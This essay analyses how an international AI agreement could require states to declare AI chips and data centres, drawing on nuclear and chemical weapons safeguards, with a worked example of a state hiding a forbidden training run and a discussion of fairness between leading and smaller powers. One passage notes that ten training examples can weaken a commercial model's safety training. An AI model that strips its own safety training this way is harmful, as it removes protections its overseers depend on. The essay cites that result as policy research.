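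Governments also use large computers for intelligence and defence. To allow for this, Article VII.5 of the draft treaty lets the agency vary its methods according to how likely a site is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. At a sensitive site, inspectors might rely more on automatic monitoring and have less physical access.

Any party could benefit from this clause, but the countries with the most secret computing would benefit most. The clause is much narrower than the American national security exclusion, which can keep a site out of the nuclear declaration altogether. A military data centre with more than 16 H100-equivalents would stay on the register, and the agency would still have to satisfy itself that nobody was training prohibited models there, so the clause resembles managed access more than an exclusion. Scher and colleagues admit that different treatment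 could damage the agreement if other parties thought it unfair.

Under the draft, the agency decides which sites are sensitive, working with the members of the Council. An American intelligence service would presumably want to decide for itself, as American departments do under the nuclear protocol. But a data centre that the United States exempted on its own word might be large enough to break the treaty.

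### Checking what the leaders declare

The IAEA uses the five nuclear-weapon states' declarations mainly to learn about other countries. Under most AI proposals, the leading AI powers' own training runs would be the main concern, so their declarations would have to be verifiable. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to confirm both that the uses a state declares are genuine and comply with the rules, and that it has no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

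They describe six largely independent ways to do this:

- security features inside the chips that log what each chip does
- taps that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The sensors would allow something close to nuclear material accounting. Inspectors would use a data centre's power consumption to estimate how much computing took place there. They would then add up the computing the operator declared, rerun samples of it to check the declarations, and compare the total with the estimate. A large difference would suggest an undeclared training run, much as "material unaccounted for" can point to missing plutonium.

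Some of the devices needed for the technical methods do not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around these methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Intelligence agencies could also start work at once.

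An early agreement would therefore rely on intelligence, which would favour the leading powers far more than other parties. The United States and China can watch each other's data centres by satellite and recruit informants, and the draft treaty explicitly supports their separate intelligence efforts. Most other parties would have to trust what one of the two chose to tell them. They have more to gain from sensors and taps that an international agency could operate, so slow progress on those devices would hurt them most.

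Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that one with fewer than 100 may be very hard to detect. They suggest that parties could declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, and those above 10,000 in the next thirty days. The leading powers would then declare before almost everyone else, starting with the sites where a false declaration is easiest to expose. But states would have more time to hide smaller clusters.

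### What a country without frontier developers may want

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, is more concerned with who can use AI at all than with who declares what. The paper cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud computing regions and only 30 had regions with the processors used for AI. China and the United States together had 49 such regions, against 52 in the rest of the world.

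For many countries outside this group, the main alternative to renting AI from a foreign company is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its weights for anyone to download and adapt. Gomes argues that restricting these models would leave poorer countries more dependent and push users towards unsupervised providers. Gomes instead proposes safeguards built into chips, such as a secure record of training runs and limits on work that the chip cannot verify, overseen by an international body with a role similar to the IAEA's.

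Gomes also points out a weakness in thresholds based on training. They suit the companies that train the largest models, but they miss people who later modify a smaller model. In one experiment the paper cites, ten training examples and less than $0.20 were enough to weaken a commercial model's safety training. A declaration of large clusters would not record such a change. The declaration could still serve its own purpose, but other rules would have to address a good deal of misuse.

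The Secure Chips Agreement and the draft treaty both offer access to chips as a reward for joining, and Belfield's agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI. Gomes's argument suggests that countries without frontier developers would judge an agreement largely by whether those promises were real. The draft treaty's offer is limited, since the treaty would permit the use of existing AI but stop everyone from training better general-purpose models.

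### Domestic thresholds

Some domestic laws already impose heavier duties on larger developers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, which brings additional obligations. EU guidelines treat training compute of 10²³ FLOP, combined with the ability to produce language, images or video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. California's law on frontier AI, as enacted in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and adds duties for those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These laws regulate companies rather than states, but they put most of the burden on firms from the leading AI powers, and a government could use the information it collects from them to prepare an international declaration.

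### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Scher and colleagues also sketch how governments might reach their treaty in stages, with heavier duties for the leading powers. In the first stage, the United States and China, perhaps with a few like-minded countries, would track AI chips and make limited declarations about them. In the second, the two powers would set up secure channels between officials and announce major training runs in advance. Each year they would also confidentially tell each other the location and size of their data centres and the capabilities of their most consequential AI systems. Other countries would begin by voluntarily reporting how many large data centres and models they had. Binding limits would come after these steps.

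The United States and China have taken one of these steps. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely. Neither passage mentions declaring chips, data centres or training runs. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

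An incident channel can work without such a declaration, because a government can warn its rival that an AI system has attacked a power grid without revealing how many chips it owns. The negotiators also avoided export controls on chips, the subject most closely tied to computing power. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's proposal for incident alerts, made to Chinese officials shortly before the summit, left these controls out. Omitting them probably made the channel easier to agree on, but it also postponed a dispute that any declaration would reopen, since China would have to reveal which controlled chips it had obtained.

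The next round of the dialogue was due by November 2026, according to the White House announcement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Both governments described the dialogue as an exchange of views, which would not require either to disclose how much computing power it has.

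## Three designs for AI declarations compared with numbers

This example uses invented figures to show how much different declaration rules would reveal. Suppose the world has 20 million identical AI accelerators. State A has 13 million, state B has 4 million, state C has 1 million, and forty other states have 2 million between them. All have joined an agreement that restricts very large training runs. State B wants to break it by secretly training a model on 500,000 accelerators for 100 days.

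If the accelerators are H100s, this run would need a third of the capacity of the largest known data centre, which has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At 30% of their top speed, a common working assumption, the chips would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP over the run. The largest real training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

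### What each state would declare

Under a link condition copied from the Additional Protocols of Russia and China, A and B declare only the accelerators that serve other parties, such as chips they rent to foreign customers. C and the forty others declare everything.

Researchers have proposed a domestic US rule with a similar trigger. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025) reports that exporters would have to notify the US government when more than 100 advanced items change location or owner and a foreign place or company is involved. The notices would not cover chips that stay in the United States with a domestic owner.

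It can also be hard to tell who uses a chip, because most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. B would therefore need its cloud companies' customer records to apply the link condition honestly.

Under a security exclusion copied from the US Additional Protocol, every party declares all its accelerators, except that A and B may leave out those they consider directly significant for national security. A leaves out 10% of its accelerators and B 30%.

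A cluster threshold modelled on the chemical industry rules requires every party to declare each cluster of more than 10,000 accelerators. These clusters hold 90% of the accelerators in A and B, 80% of those in C and 20% of those in the other forty states.

| Accelerators (millions) | Link condition | Security exclusion | Cluster threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declares, out of 13 | 1.5 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
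| B declares, out of 4 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| C declares, out of 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Forty others declare, out of 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Total declared, out of 20 | 5.0 (25%) | 17.5 (87.5%) | 16.5 (82.5%) |
| B leaves undeclared | 3.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

### Could B hide the run?

Under the link condition, B has 3.5 million undeclared accelerators, enough for seven such runs at once. Under the security exclusion, it has 1.2 million, enough for two. B does not have to make a false declaration in either case. It could even put all 1.2 million excluded accelerators on one site. Other countries would probably see the site from space, but B could say it was a defence facility, and the agency could not show that B should have declared it.

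Under the cluster threshold, B has only 400,000 undeclared accelerators, all in clusters of 10,000 or fewer. To use 500,000 at once, it would need another 100,000. It could take them from a declared cluster and lie about their use, or build a large cluster and not register it. The threshold's main advantage over the exclusion is that a large unregistered site would be evidence of a violation, whatever B said it was for.

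An inventory alone would not reveal the first kind of lie. If B only had to report where its chips were, it could train the model openly in a declared data centre. The agreement therefore also needs ways to check what declared clusters do, such as the power sensors and reruns that Baker and colleagues describe.

A threshold of 10,000 H100s is convenient because smaller sites are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that a site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. One image classifier cited in the paper found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all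 four below that size, though four is a very small number. All of this applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a deliberately hidden site could escape notice even with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

B could also use accelerators that the agency does not know exist. Of about 20.2 million real AI chips, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would remain untraced after a more thorough search. Even the low end of the smuggling estimate for China in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is almost three times the number of accelerators B lacks. The threshold would therefore not protect the agreement for long without some control over the chip trade.

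### Why the declared share misleads

Declarations cover 87.5% of the world's accelerators under the security exclusion and 82.5% under the cluster threshold, yet B can lawfully conceal its run under the exclusion but not under the threshold. The exclusion leaves out 2.5 million accelerators, and B has almost half of them. The threshold leaves out 3.5 million, but 1.6 million of these are in the forty smaller states, which have about 40,000 each on average. None of those states alone could come close to a run on 500,000.

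The declared share can also rise without making B's run any harder. If A gave up its exclusion, the share would go from 87.5% to 94%, but B would still have 1.2 million undeclared accelerators.

The number of undeclared accelerators that one party could use on the same model would be a more useful measure, but it depends on how the accelerators are distributed. A has 1.3 million undeclared accelerators under both the exclusion and the threshold. Under the exclusion, they could all be on one site. Under the threshold, they occupy at least 130 separate clusters, so A could train on all of them only if it could make the clusters work together.

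The run takes 50 million accelerator-days, so 400,000 accelerators could finish it in 125 days instead of 100. If B's small clusters worked together perfectly, the threshold would delay the run by only 25 days.

### What two-sided chip reporting adds

The example gives B exactly 4 million accelerators, but a real inspector would not know the total. If B declared 3.6 million in large clusters, the agency could not tell whether B had another 400,000 or another 900,000. Two-sided reporting, in which the exporter and the importer each report every shipment, helps to establish the total. The agency would add B's imports and domestic production to B's opening stock, then subtract exports and scrapped chips. The result should match what B says it has.

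Suppose A reports sending 150,000 accelerators to D, one of the forty smaller states, and D reports receiving 50,000. The difference is 100,000, exactly the number B needs. The agency sees the mismatch as soon as both reports arrive, without questioning D.

D could instead report importing all 150,000 and secretly pass 100,000 to B. The import and export figures would then agree, and the agency would find the gap only by comparing D's imports with its stock. So D must declare a national total that includes its small clusters, which a cluster threshold alone does not require. A total reveals no locations, so it should be easier to ask of governments than a longer list of sites.

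The chemical weapons inspectors have long done this kind of matching, with mixed results. In the declarations for 2023, OPCW (2025) found 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the declaration threshold, and the two sides' figures disagreed for 567 of them, or 70%. In a worked example in OPCW (2022), one state declares exports of 55 tonnes and its partner declares imports of 20, a discrepancy of 35 tonnes. Many mismatches have mundane causes. States had no agreed understanding of "import" and "export", according to WTO, and the parties had to adopt common guidance in 2008. If most chip shipments produced a mismatch, inspectors would have hundreds of queries to resolve, and D's missing 100,000 would be only one of them.

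Declarations match much better for Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous. The sending and receiving states both declared 28 of the 29 transfers. These transfers are few, and states notify each one separately, whereas for Schedule 3 they add up a year's trade with each partner. States can use the Schedule 1 method for AI accelerators because accelerators are expensive and carry serial numbers. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues takes a similar approach, requiring both the sending and receiving states to arrange the route, custody and receipt of each international transfer with the agency.

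Two-sided reporting does not cover chips that B makes and installs at home, since no other country reports them. For China this gap is small now. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. If their governments reported memory exports too, the agency could estimate how many accelerators B had made, until B could make enough memory itself.

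### Training across many small clusters

B's 400,000 accelerators are harmless under the threshold only if small clusters cannot train a large model together, but such training is becoming more feasible. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. A family of methods called DiLoCo lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes, so they communicate far less.

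*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can provide. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training. Models trained this way scored 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for the usual method. The system can also mix different generations of chips, which would suit a government using whatever chips it could get. But 12 billion parameters is small for a frontier model, so this is better evidence about bandwidth than about a run of B's size. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) is more encouraging for B, because it cites experiments in which such methods became more effective as models grew.

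Spreading the work across sites wastes computing power. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting computing power by a factor of 1.5, and on that trend 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing power as one site for the same result. B's forty clusters would need about twice as much, so its run would take about 255 days instead of 125. That delay is an obstacle but hardly prohibitive.

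Epoch AI considers it unlikely that projects training over the internet will reach the frontier this decade. Their largest runs have used about 1,000 times less computing power than the biggest models, although they have been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. The main obstacle is that such projects cannot gather enough chips, so the forecast is less reassuring about B, which already has the chips and could lay its own fibre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates that a 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated cable, would take at most 5% longer than on a single site and add less than 1% to construction costs. Each of those sites would use at least 300 megawatts, so a threshold of 10,000 accelerators would cover all of them. The study shows that distance matters little, but it leaves open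 how well much smaller sites would perform.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) discusses limiting the connections between groups of chips so severely that communication would take up more than 99% of a training run's time. Inspectors could impose such limits at declared sites, but they do not visit B's small clusters.

A better remedy is to apply the threshold to owners, so that an agreement could require any owner with more than 10,000 accelerators in total to declare every site. Baker and colleagues define a cluster as an interconnected collection of AI servers, so states could dispute whether forty sites joined by ordinary internet links are one cluster or forty. Under an owner threshold, to avoid declaring, B would have to divide its hardware among at least forty owners that appeared to be independent, and keep all of them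 quiet.

### More efficient algorithms

Better algorithms and data also keep reducing the computing power that B's run would need, but estimates of the yearly improvement vary widely. The table applies some of these estimates to B's run, keeping its length at 100 days and ignoring the losses from spreading it over several sites.

| Source | Yearly fall in computing power needed | Accelerators needed after one year | Time until the run fits in one undeclared cluster |
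|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as an annual rate | 2.23-fold | 224,000 | 4.9 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 83,000 to 250,000 | 2.2 to 5.6 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 50,000 | 1.7 years |
| MIRI's high estimate | 60-fold | 8,300 | Just under a year |

The tenfold figure comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which gives an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold and calls the evidence shoddy. Researchers often do not know how much computing power a model took to train, and some trend lines rest on a handful of models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls. That is the right measure for B if it wants to reproduce an existing model, but the estimate depends partly on subjective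 weights. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks and also finds faster progress than earlier work, though its findings are broadly consistent with that work.

The best argument for a slower rate is that much of the measured gain came from a few changes that help large runs most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. For tiny runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress may have brought only a 20-fold improvement. That offers little reassurance about undeclared clusters, because 10,000 H100s can perform 10¹⁶ operations in about a thousandth of a second.

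Even at the slowest rate in the table, the computing power needed halves each year, so after one year the 255-day run across B's forty small clusters would take about 128 days. B could do this without buying chips or making a false declaration. If B also added accelerators to its small clusters, the run would be even shorter. An agreement meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability therefore has to lower its threshold over time.

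Lowering the threshold to 100 H100s could bring in many more sites, including ones that satellites cannot tell from ordinary buildings, and a false declaration would then be far less risky for B. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals that would regulate clusters from 10¹⁸ or 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, equivalent to about 1,000 or 100 H100s. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is roughly the power that 100 H100s use.

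Tracking chips from the factory works better, because the agency follows each chip, however small its cluster. Tracking does little about chips sold before it begins, which the agency can find only through honest declarations or a search. The longer governments wait to start, the more of these chips there will be.

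## Whether an AI agreement could legitimately ask less or more of its leading powers

The leading AI powers could probably insist on short declarations, because an agreement without those powers would achieve little. Whether such an agreement would be legitimate depends mainly on its purpose. Lighter duties for the leaders can make sense if the agreement is meant to stop a dangerous capability from reaching more countries, but they make no sense if it is meant to limit what the leaders themselves build.

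### Tests of legitimacy

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of "legitimate". An institution is legitimate in the moral sense if it has the right to make rules and impose consequences for breaking them, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. The Non-Aligned Movement's complaint is evidence that many governments doubt the fairness of nuclear safeguards, but it does not show whether those governments are right.

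Buchanan and Keohane also argue that an institution can be legitimate without being fully just. Governments disagree so much about justice that they would rarely support the same institution if each insisted on full justice. Progress towards justice also requires working institutions. An AI agreement could therefore be unfair in some respects and still deserve support.

#### Consent and equality

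States are equal in law, and a treaty binds only those that accept it. The nuclear protocols are plainly legitimate by this test, since each state agreed to its own. Buchanan and Keohane think consent is not enough, because a government that systematically abuses its own people has no right to rule and so cannot pass one on to an international body. They add that a weak democracy may have no real choice about joining a body such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), because staying out would do it serious harm.

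They still presume that an institution is illegitimate unless democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it. On this view, an AI agreement would need China's signature to work, but that signature would not show that the agreement's terms were right.

Simpson (2004), in *Great powers and outlaw states*, describes how a legal order based on sovereign equality has accommodated the privileges of great powers since the early nineteenth century. The United Nations Charter declares all members equal but gives five of them, the same five that are the nuclear-weapon states, permanent seats on the Security Council with a veto. Simpson (2004), in *The Great Powers, sovereign equality and the making of the United Nations*, shows how this arrangement gained legitimacy at the founding conference in 1945 despite the reluctance of weaker states.

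Such an arrangement is called "legalised hegemony". Simpson's *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux* defines it as one in which minor powers recognise the superior status of a powerful elite as a political fact, and certain privileges, rights and duties follow from that status. Members of the elite treat each other roughly as equals. The definition describes how privilege works without justifying it, but it is useful to drafters because it includes duties. A leading AI power that wanted only the privileges would be asking for more than the definition gives great powers.

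#### Reasons that others could accept

Buchanan and Keohane want support for an institution to rest on moral reasons that are accessible to people with different interests and outlooks. They propose three main criteria:

- It does not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights.
- It provides benefits that states could not get without it, and no feasible alternative would provide much greater ones.
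- Its conduct matches its own procedures and goals.

The more of these criteria an institution satisfies, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. It might fail one or two and still be legitimate if the alternative were bad enough and it had the means and the will to improve. Its officials must also justify controversial policies in public, so that outsiders can challenge them. A leading power should therefore be able to justify an unequal declaration with a reason that Brazil or Indonesia could accept without sharing its interests.

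#### Fit between duty and purpose

Environmental law has the most developed rules on unequal duties. *Differential Treatment in International Environmental Law* (Rajamani 2013), a presentation to a UN climate workshop, justifies such duties in principle by a state's contribution to the problem and its capacity to act. There is also a practical reason for them, which is that tailoring duties to circumstances brings in more states and so makes a treaty more effective.

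Rajamani also sets two limits on unequal treatment. It should end when it begins to detract from the treaty's object and purpose, or when the relevant differences between the parties no longer exist. Applying either limit takes judgement, because states can read a treaty's purpose broadly or narrowly and disagree about which differences are relevant.

Environmental negotiators mostly used these grounds to help poorer countries, but the nuclear protocols ease the duties of some of the world's most powerful states. If the leading AI powers asked for lighter duties too, both grounds of principle would count against them, since they contribute most to the risk and can do most about it. They would have to rely on the practical ground or on the purpose of the agreement.

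### Three possible aims

| Aim | What other parties need to know | Who has most of that information | Duties that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a dangerous capability from spreading | Who else is acquiring it, and from whom | Suppliers and the states acquiring it | Leaders declare less about domestic work, but all transfers |
| Limit frontier development | Whether anyone is training beyond the limit | Leaders | Leaders declare at least as much as everyone else |
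| Share warnings of incidents | What went wrong, which systems it affects and how to fix them | Developers, mostly in the leading countries | Everyone reports; leaders also help with repairs |

#### Stopping the spread

The nuclear precedent fits this aim best. Suppose the leading powers may lawfully have AI models that can help design a biological weapon, and no other state may. Inspectors would need to know who else was trying to get such a model, and they would learn little by searching for them in the leading countries. A link condition would give inspectors much of this information if it covered chip exports, computing power rented to foreign customers and technical help.

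AI can also spread without a foreign partner. When a company publishes a model's weights, people in every country can download them, but a rule copied from the Russian or Chinese protocol would not require the release to be declared. Thieves could also copy unpublished weights from a badly protected data centre. The leading powers would therefore have to declare planned releases and describe how they secure their most dangerous models, even though both are domestic matters. Their declarations could still be shorter than other countries' declarations, but not as short as Russia's nuclear declaration.

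These lighter duties would follow from a more basic inequality, which would need its own justification. In the nuclear case, that inequality is the right of five states to have bombs. The drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had little choice but to accept it, because all five had already tested them. Scher and colleagues point out that the treaty restrains a threat that already exists, whereas their own draft would prevent one from arising. If no state has a capability yet, drafters have no possessors to accommodate, and the main reason for the nuclear treaty's two classes of states does not apply.

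States would also have to agree that the capability was dangerous, because a government that doubts the danger has no reason to accept a privilege based on it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that scholars contrast the lack of consensus on AI risks with the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima.

#### Limiting frontier development

If the agreement limits the largest training runs, the leading powers most need checking. Exempting them would defeat the agreement's purpose and so breach Rajamani's first limit. In the numerical example, a leading power that withheld 30% of its accelerators from its declaration on security grounds could train a forbidden model without declaring anything false.

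Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate if its practices predictably undermine the goals that justify it. One of their examples is the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s, which relaxed its lending standards for countries with rich and powerful patrons. An AI agency that enforced a training limit on everyone except the states most able to exceed it would be a worse case.

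A leader might promise to respect the limit without declaring anything. Its main rival would probably not be satisfied, because it could not tell whether the leader was keeping the promise. Small states could reasonably declare less under this aim, since a country with a few thousand accelerators cannot train a frontier model. Drafters would have to review that exemption as training became cheaper.

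#### Sharing warnings

A developer usually knows the most about a failure in its own model. It has test results and usage records, and often only it can repair the model. Since most frontier developers are in the United States and China, those two governments could obtain most of the useful information. People elsewhere may still notice the harm first, for instance if a Brazilian hospital finds that an American model is giving dangerous advice.

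The fairest rule would therefore require every party to report what it knows about any serious incident. The leading powers would report more because they would know more. Governments set a precedent in 1986, after the Chernobyl accident, when they adopted a convention that requires every party to report nuclear accidents that could spread dangerous radiation across a border.

Leading powers should also owe some extra help, such as telling foreign users how to protect themselves. The channel that the United States and China agreed to create in September 2026 includes only those two countries, so a Brazilian hospital would depend on their goodwill for a warning. Because a warning about an unrepaired weakness could help attackers, leading powers should first tell the people who can fix it, but they should eventually tell everyone else too.

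An agreement with more than one of these aims would need separate rules for each. Leading powers could leave domestic training runs out of a declaration about the spread of AI, but those runs are the main thing they would have to declare under a training limit.

### The case for asking less

Even critics of the leading powers could accept that these states have a reason to withhold AI information that could help others acquire a dangerous capability. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects warhead designs for the same reason. A training method is easier to copy than a chip, and an inspector who understood the method could remember it and share it at home without taking any documents. Every party that wants to stop dangerous models from spreading has an interest in preventing this.

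This reason applies well to training code and data, which Scher and colleagues would make developers report, but hardly to a chip inventory. Knowing that a site has 200,000 accelerators does not help anyone design a model. The site's address might help a saboteur, but satellites can already find sites of that size. The leading powers could protect their methods by restricting what inspectors see at a site, as managed access does, and still declare all their chips.

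A more common argument for asking less of leading powers is that they will not join otherwise. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) says that AI rules will have to be global to be effective, partly because dangerous actors can move or hide their location. Buchanan and Keohane argue that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states that dominate an institution than from powerful states acting outside one. Indonesia might therefore prefer a short American declaration to none, even if it resented having to declare more itself.

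This argument works only if the shorter declaration still achieves something. A leader that joined a training limit but kept its own training secret would contribute little beyond its signature. Rajamani also warns that favours for some states can disenchant the rest, so a concession that brings in one leader may drive others away.

Other parties also can't easily tell how large a concession a leader really needs. In the 1997 negotiations, Britain said that the five nuclear-weapon states would go no further than their joint text, yet they later accepted Australia's addition of two words. The change was small, but it suggests that other states should test a leader's final offer before accepting it.

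Administrative burden is the weakest reason for asking less of the leading powers. The United States would have the most to declare, but large holders have less paperwork per chip. One entry could cover an American data centre with 100,000 accelerators, while a small country with ten clusters of 1,000 would need ten entries for a tenth as many chips. The burden may justify inspecting only a sample of American sites, but it does not justify leaving the other sites undeclared.

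### The case for asking more

One argument for asking more of the leading powers is that they train the most capable models, so an accident or misuse involving those models could do the most harm, including to people in countries with no say over them. The 1992 climate convention placed more duties on the countries with the largest share of past emissions for a similar reason.

The comparison with emissions is imperfect because a tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect whoever emits it, while a careless developer with 50,000 accelerators may create more danger than a careful one with a million. Most of the danger from AI also lies in the future. The chemical weapons rules are therefore a better model than the climate lists, because they base a state's duties on what it holds now. A threshold for computing power would put most of the burden on the leading powers without naming or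 blaming them.

An agreement could also ask more of its leading powers because they have the money and engineers to do more than others. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes sharing responsibilities according to each country's level of development, technological capacity and "governance foundation".

Being able to do something does not by itself create a duty to do it. Buchanan and Keohane call it "duty dumping" to assume that an institution has a duty simply because it has the resources and nobody else is acting, and the point applies equally to states. Ability is a good reason to ask the leading powers to fund the agency and train officials in other countries, but a weaker reason to make their declarations longer. Such funding and training would help with a problem that the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) identifies, that poorer countries may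 have to adopt standards they lack the resources to enforce.

Basing declaration duties on governance could backfire. A rich state with huge new data centres and an inexperienced regulator might have to declare less than its neighbours, which would attract developers who wanted to avoid scrutiny. It would be better to help such a state with its declaration than to exempt it.

The most persuasive reason to ask more of the leading powers is to give rivals assurance about each other. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), countries may be unable to trust each other not to run secret AI projects unless they make early agreements against secrecy. The paper suggests that world powers could track the location of all AI chips, or ban data centres in bunkers and on submarines.

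The United States and China would both gain from exchanging declarations. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's, which is long enough for two consecutive secret training runs of 100 days each. Neither government can be confident of its position without knowing what the other is training, so each could offer its own declaration out of self-interest, in return for its rival's.

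The leading powers might still hesitate, because declarations could reveal how small the United States' lead was and would require China to account for smuggled chips. The two could reduce these risks by exchanging declarations in confidence, but then nobody else would get any assurance. As a compromise, they could also send the full declarations to the agency and let it publish national totals and its conclusions.

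### What leaders would owe in return

The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives non-nuclear-weapon states two main promises in return for renouncing nuclear weapons. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information for that purpose. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

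The ICJ (1996), the UN's main court, considered Article VI in an advisory opinion. Its judges split seven to seven on the central passage about the use of nuclear weapons but agreed unanimously that states must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. The article mentions only pursuing negotiations, but the court read it as "an obligation to achieve a precise result". In remarks published by PNND, a network of parliamentarians working for disarmament, a speaker notes that the court's finding does not depend on the treaty alone. The court also cited General Assembly resolutions going back to the first, in January 1946.

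The court's advisory opinion is not binding and set no deadline. It also observed that the duty formally applied to all 182 states then in the treaty, so the five nuclear-weapon states can say that other states share it, though only those five have arsenals that the treaty recognises. Since Article VI has no timetable, measure of progress or inspectorate, a nuclear-weapon state can claim for decades that it is negotiating in good faith, and other parties have no agreed way to show otherwise.

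The other parties also gave up a source of leverage when the treaty was extended indefinitely on 11 May 1995. According to the treaty text published by UNODA, the parties had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. With fixed periods, the non-nuclear-weapon states could have asked for progress on disarmament before each renewal. The treaty might have lapsed, but the five would have had a stronger reason to keep their promise.

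Review conferences have been a poor substitute, though the quarrel over Iran in May 2026 showed that disarmament is not the only reason they fail. That November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

An AI agreement could avoid this weakness by giving every privilege an end date. Suppose it let leaders omit the details of domestic training from their declarations for three years. In return, they would have to meet an agreed security standard for their most dangerous models within the first year and let the agency check it. After three years, the exemption would end unless a majority of the other parties voted to renew it, so nobody would have to prove that a leader had acted in bad faith. Buchanan and Keohane likewise suggest that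 states could periodically reaffirm the treaties behind an institution, which would keep their consent up to date.

The commitments that leading powers make in return should also match the privilege they keep. Access to chips and models would be the AI counterpart of Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many countries would value it. But it would not reassure a government that feared attack with a capability only the leaders were allowed to have. Leaders that kept such a capability would owe other parties limits on its use, protection against its theft and a credible plan for ending the inequality.

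### How a fixed list of leaders would age

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's list of nuclear-weapon states is almost impossible to change. An amendment needs a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's Board, so each of the five can block any change to its own status.

A list of AI leaders would become outdated much sooner. The world's AI computing power has recently grown 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a country that had 10% of it and bought no more chips would have about 0.3% after three years. New leaders could also emerge. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) mentions India as developing significant AI capabilities. It also argues that investment and influence over the rules reinforce each other in the leading countries, so states on the first list would probably use their position to stay there.

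Rajamani distinguishes between naming the parties in each category and defining the category by objective criteria. Criteria would keep the list current, but if leading powers had lighter duties, a state just below the threshold could shorten its declaration by buying more accelerators. The agreement would then reward the build-up it was meant to monitor. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cutoff date avoids this problem, because no state can escape inspection by testing a bomb.

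An agreement that asks less of its leading powers therefore needs to name them in a closed list with an expiry date. Heavier duties can instead apply to any state above a threshold, which would automatically bring in new leaders and release those that fell below it, provided that inspectors checked the figures.

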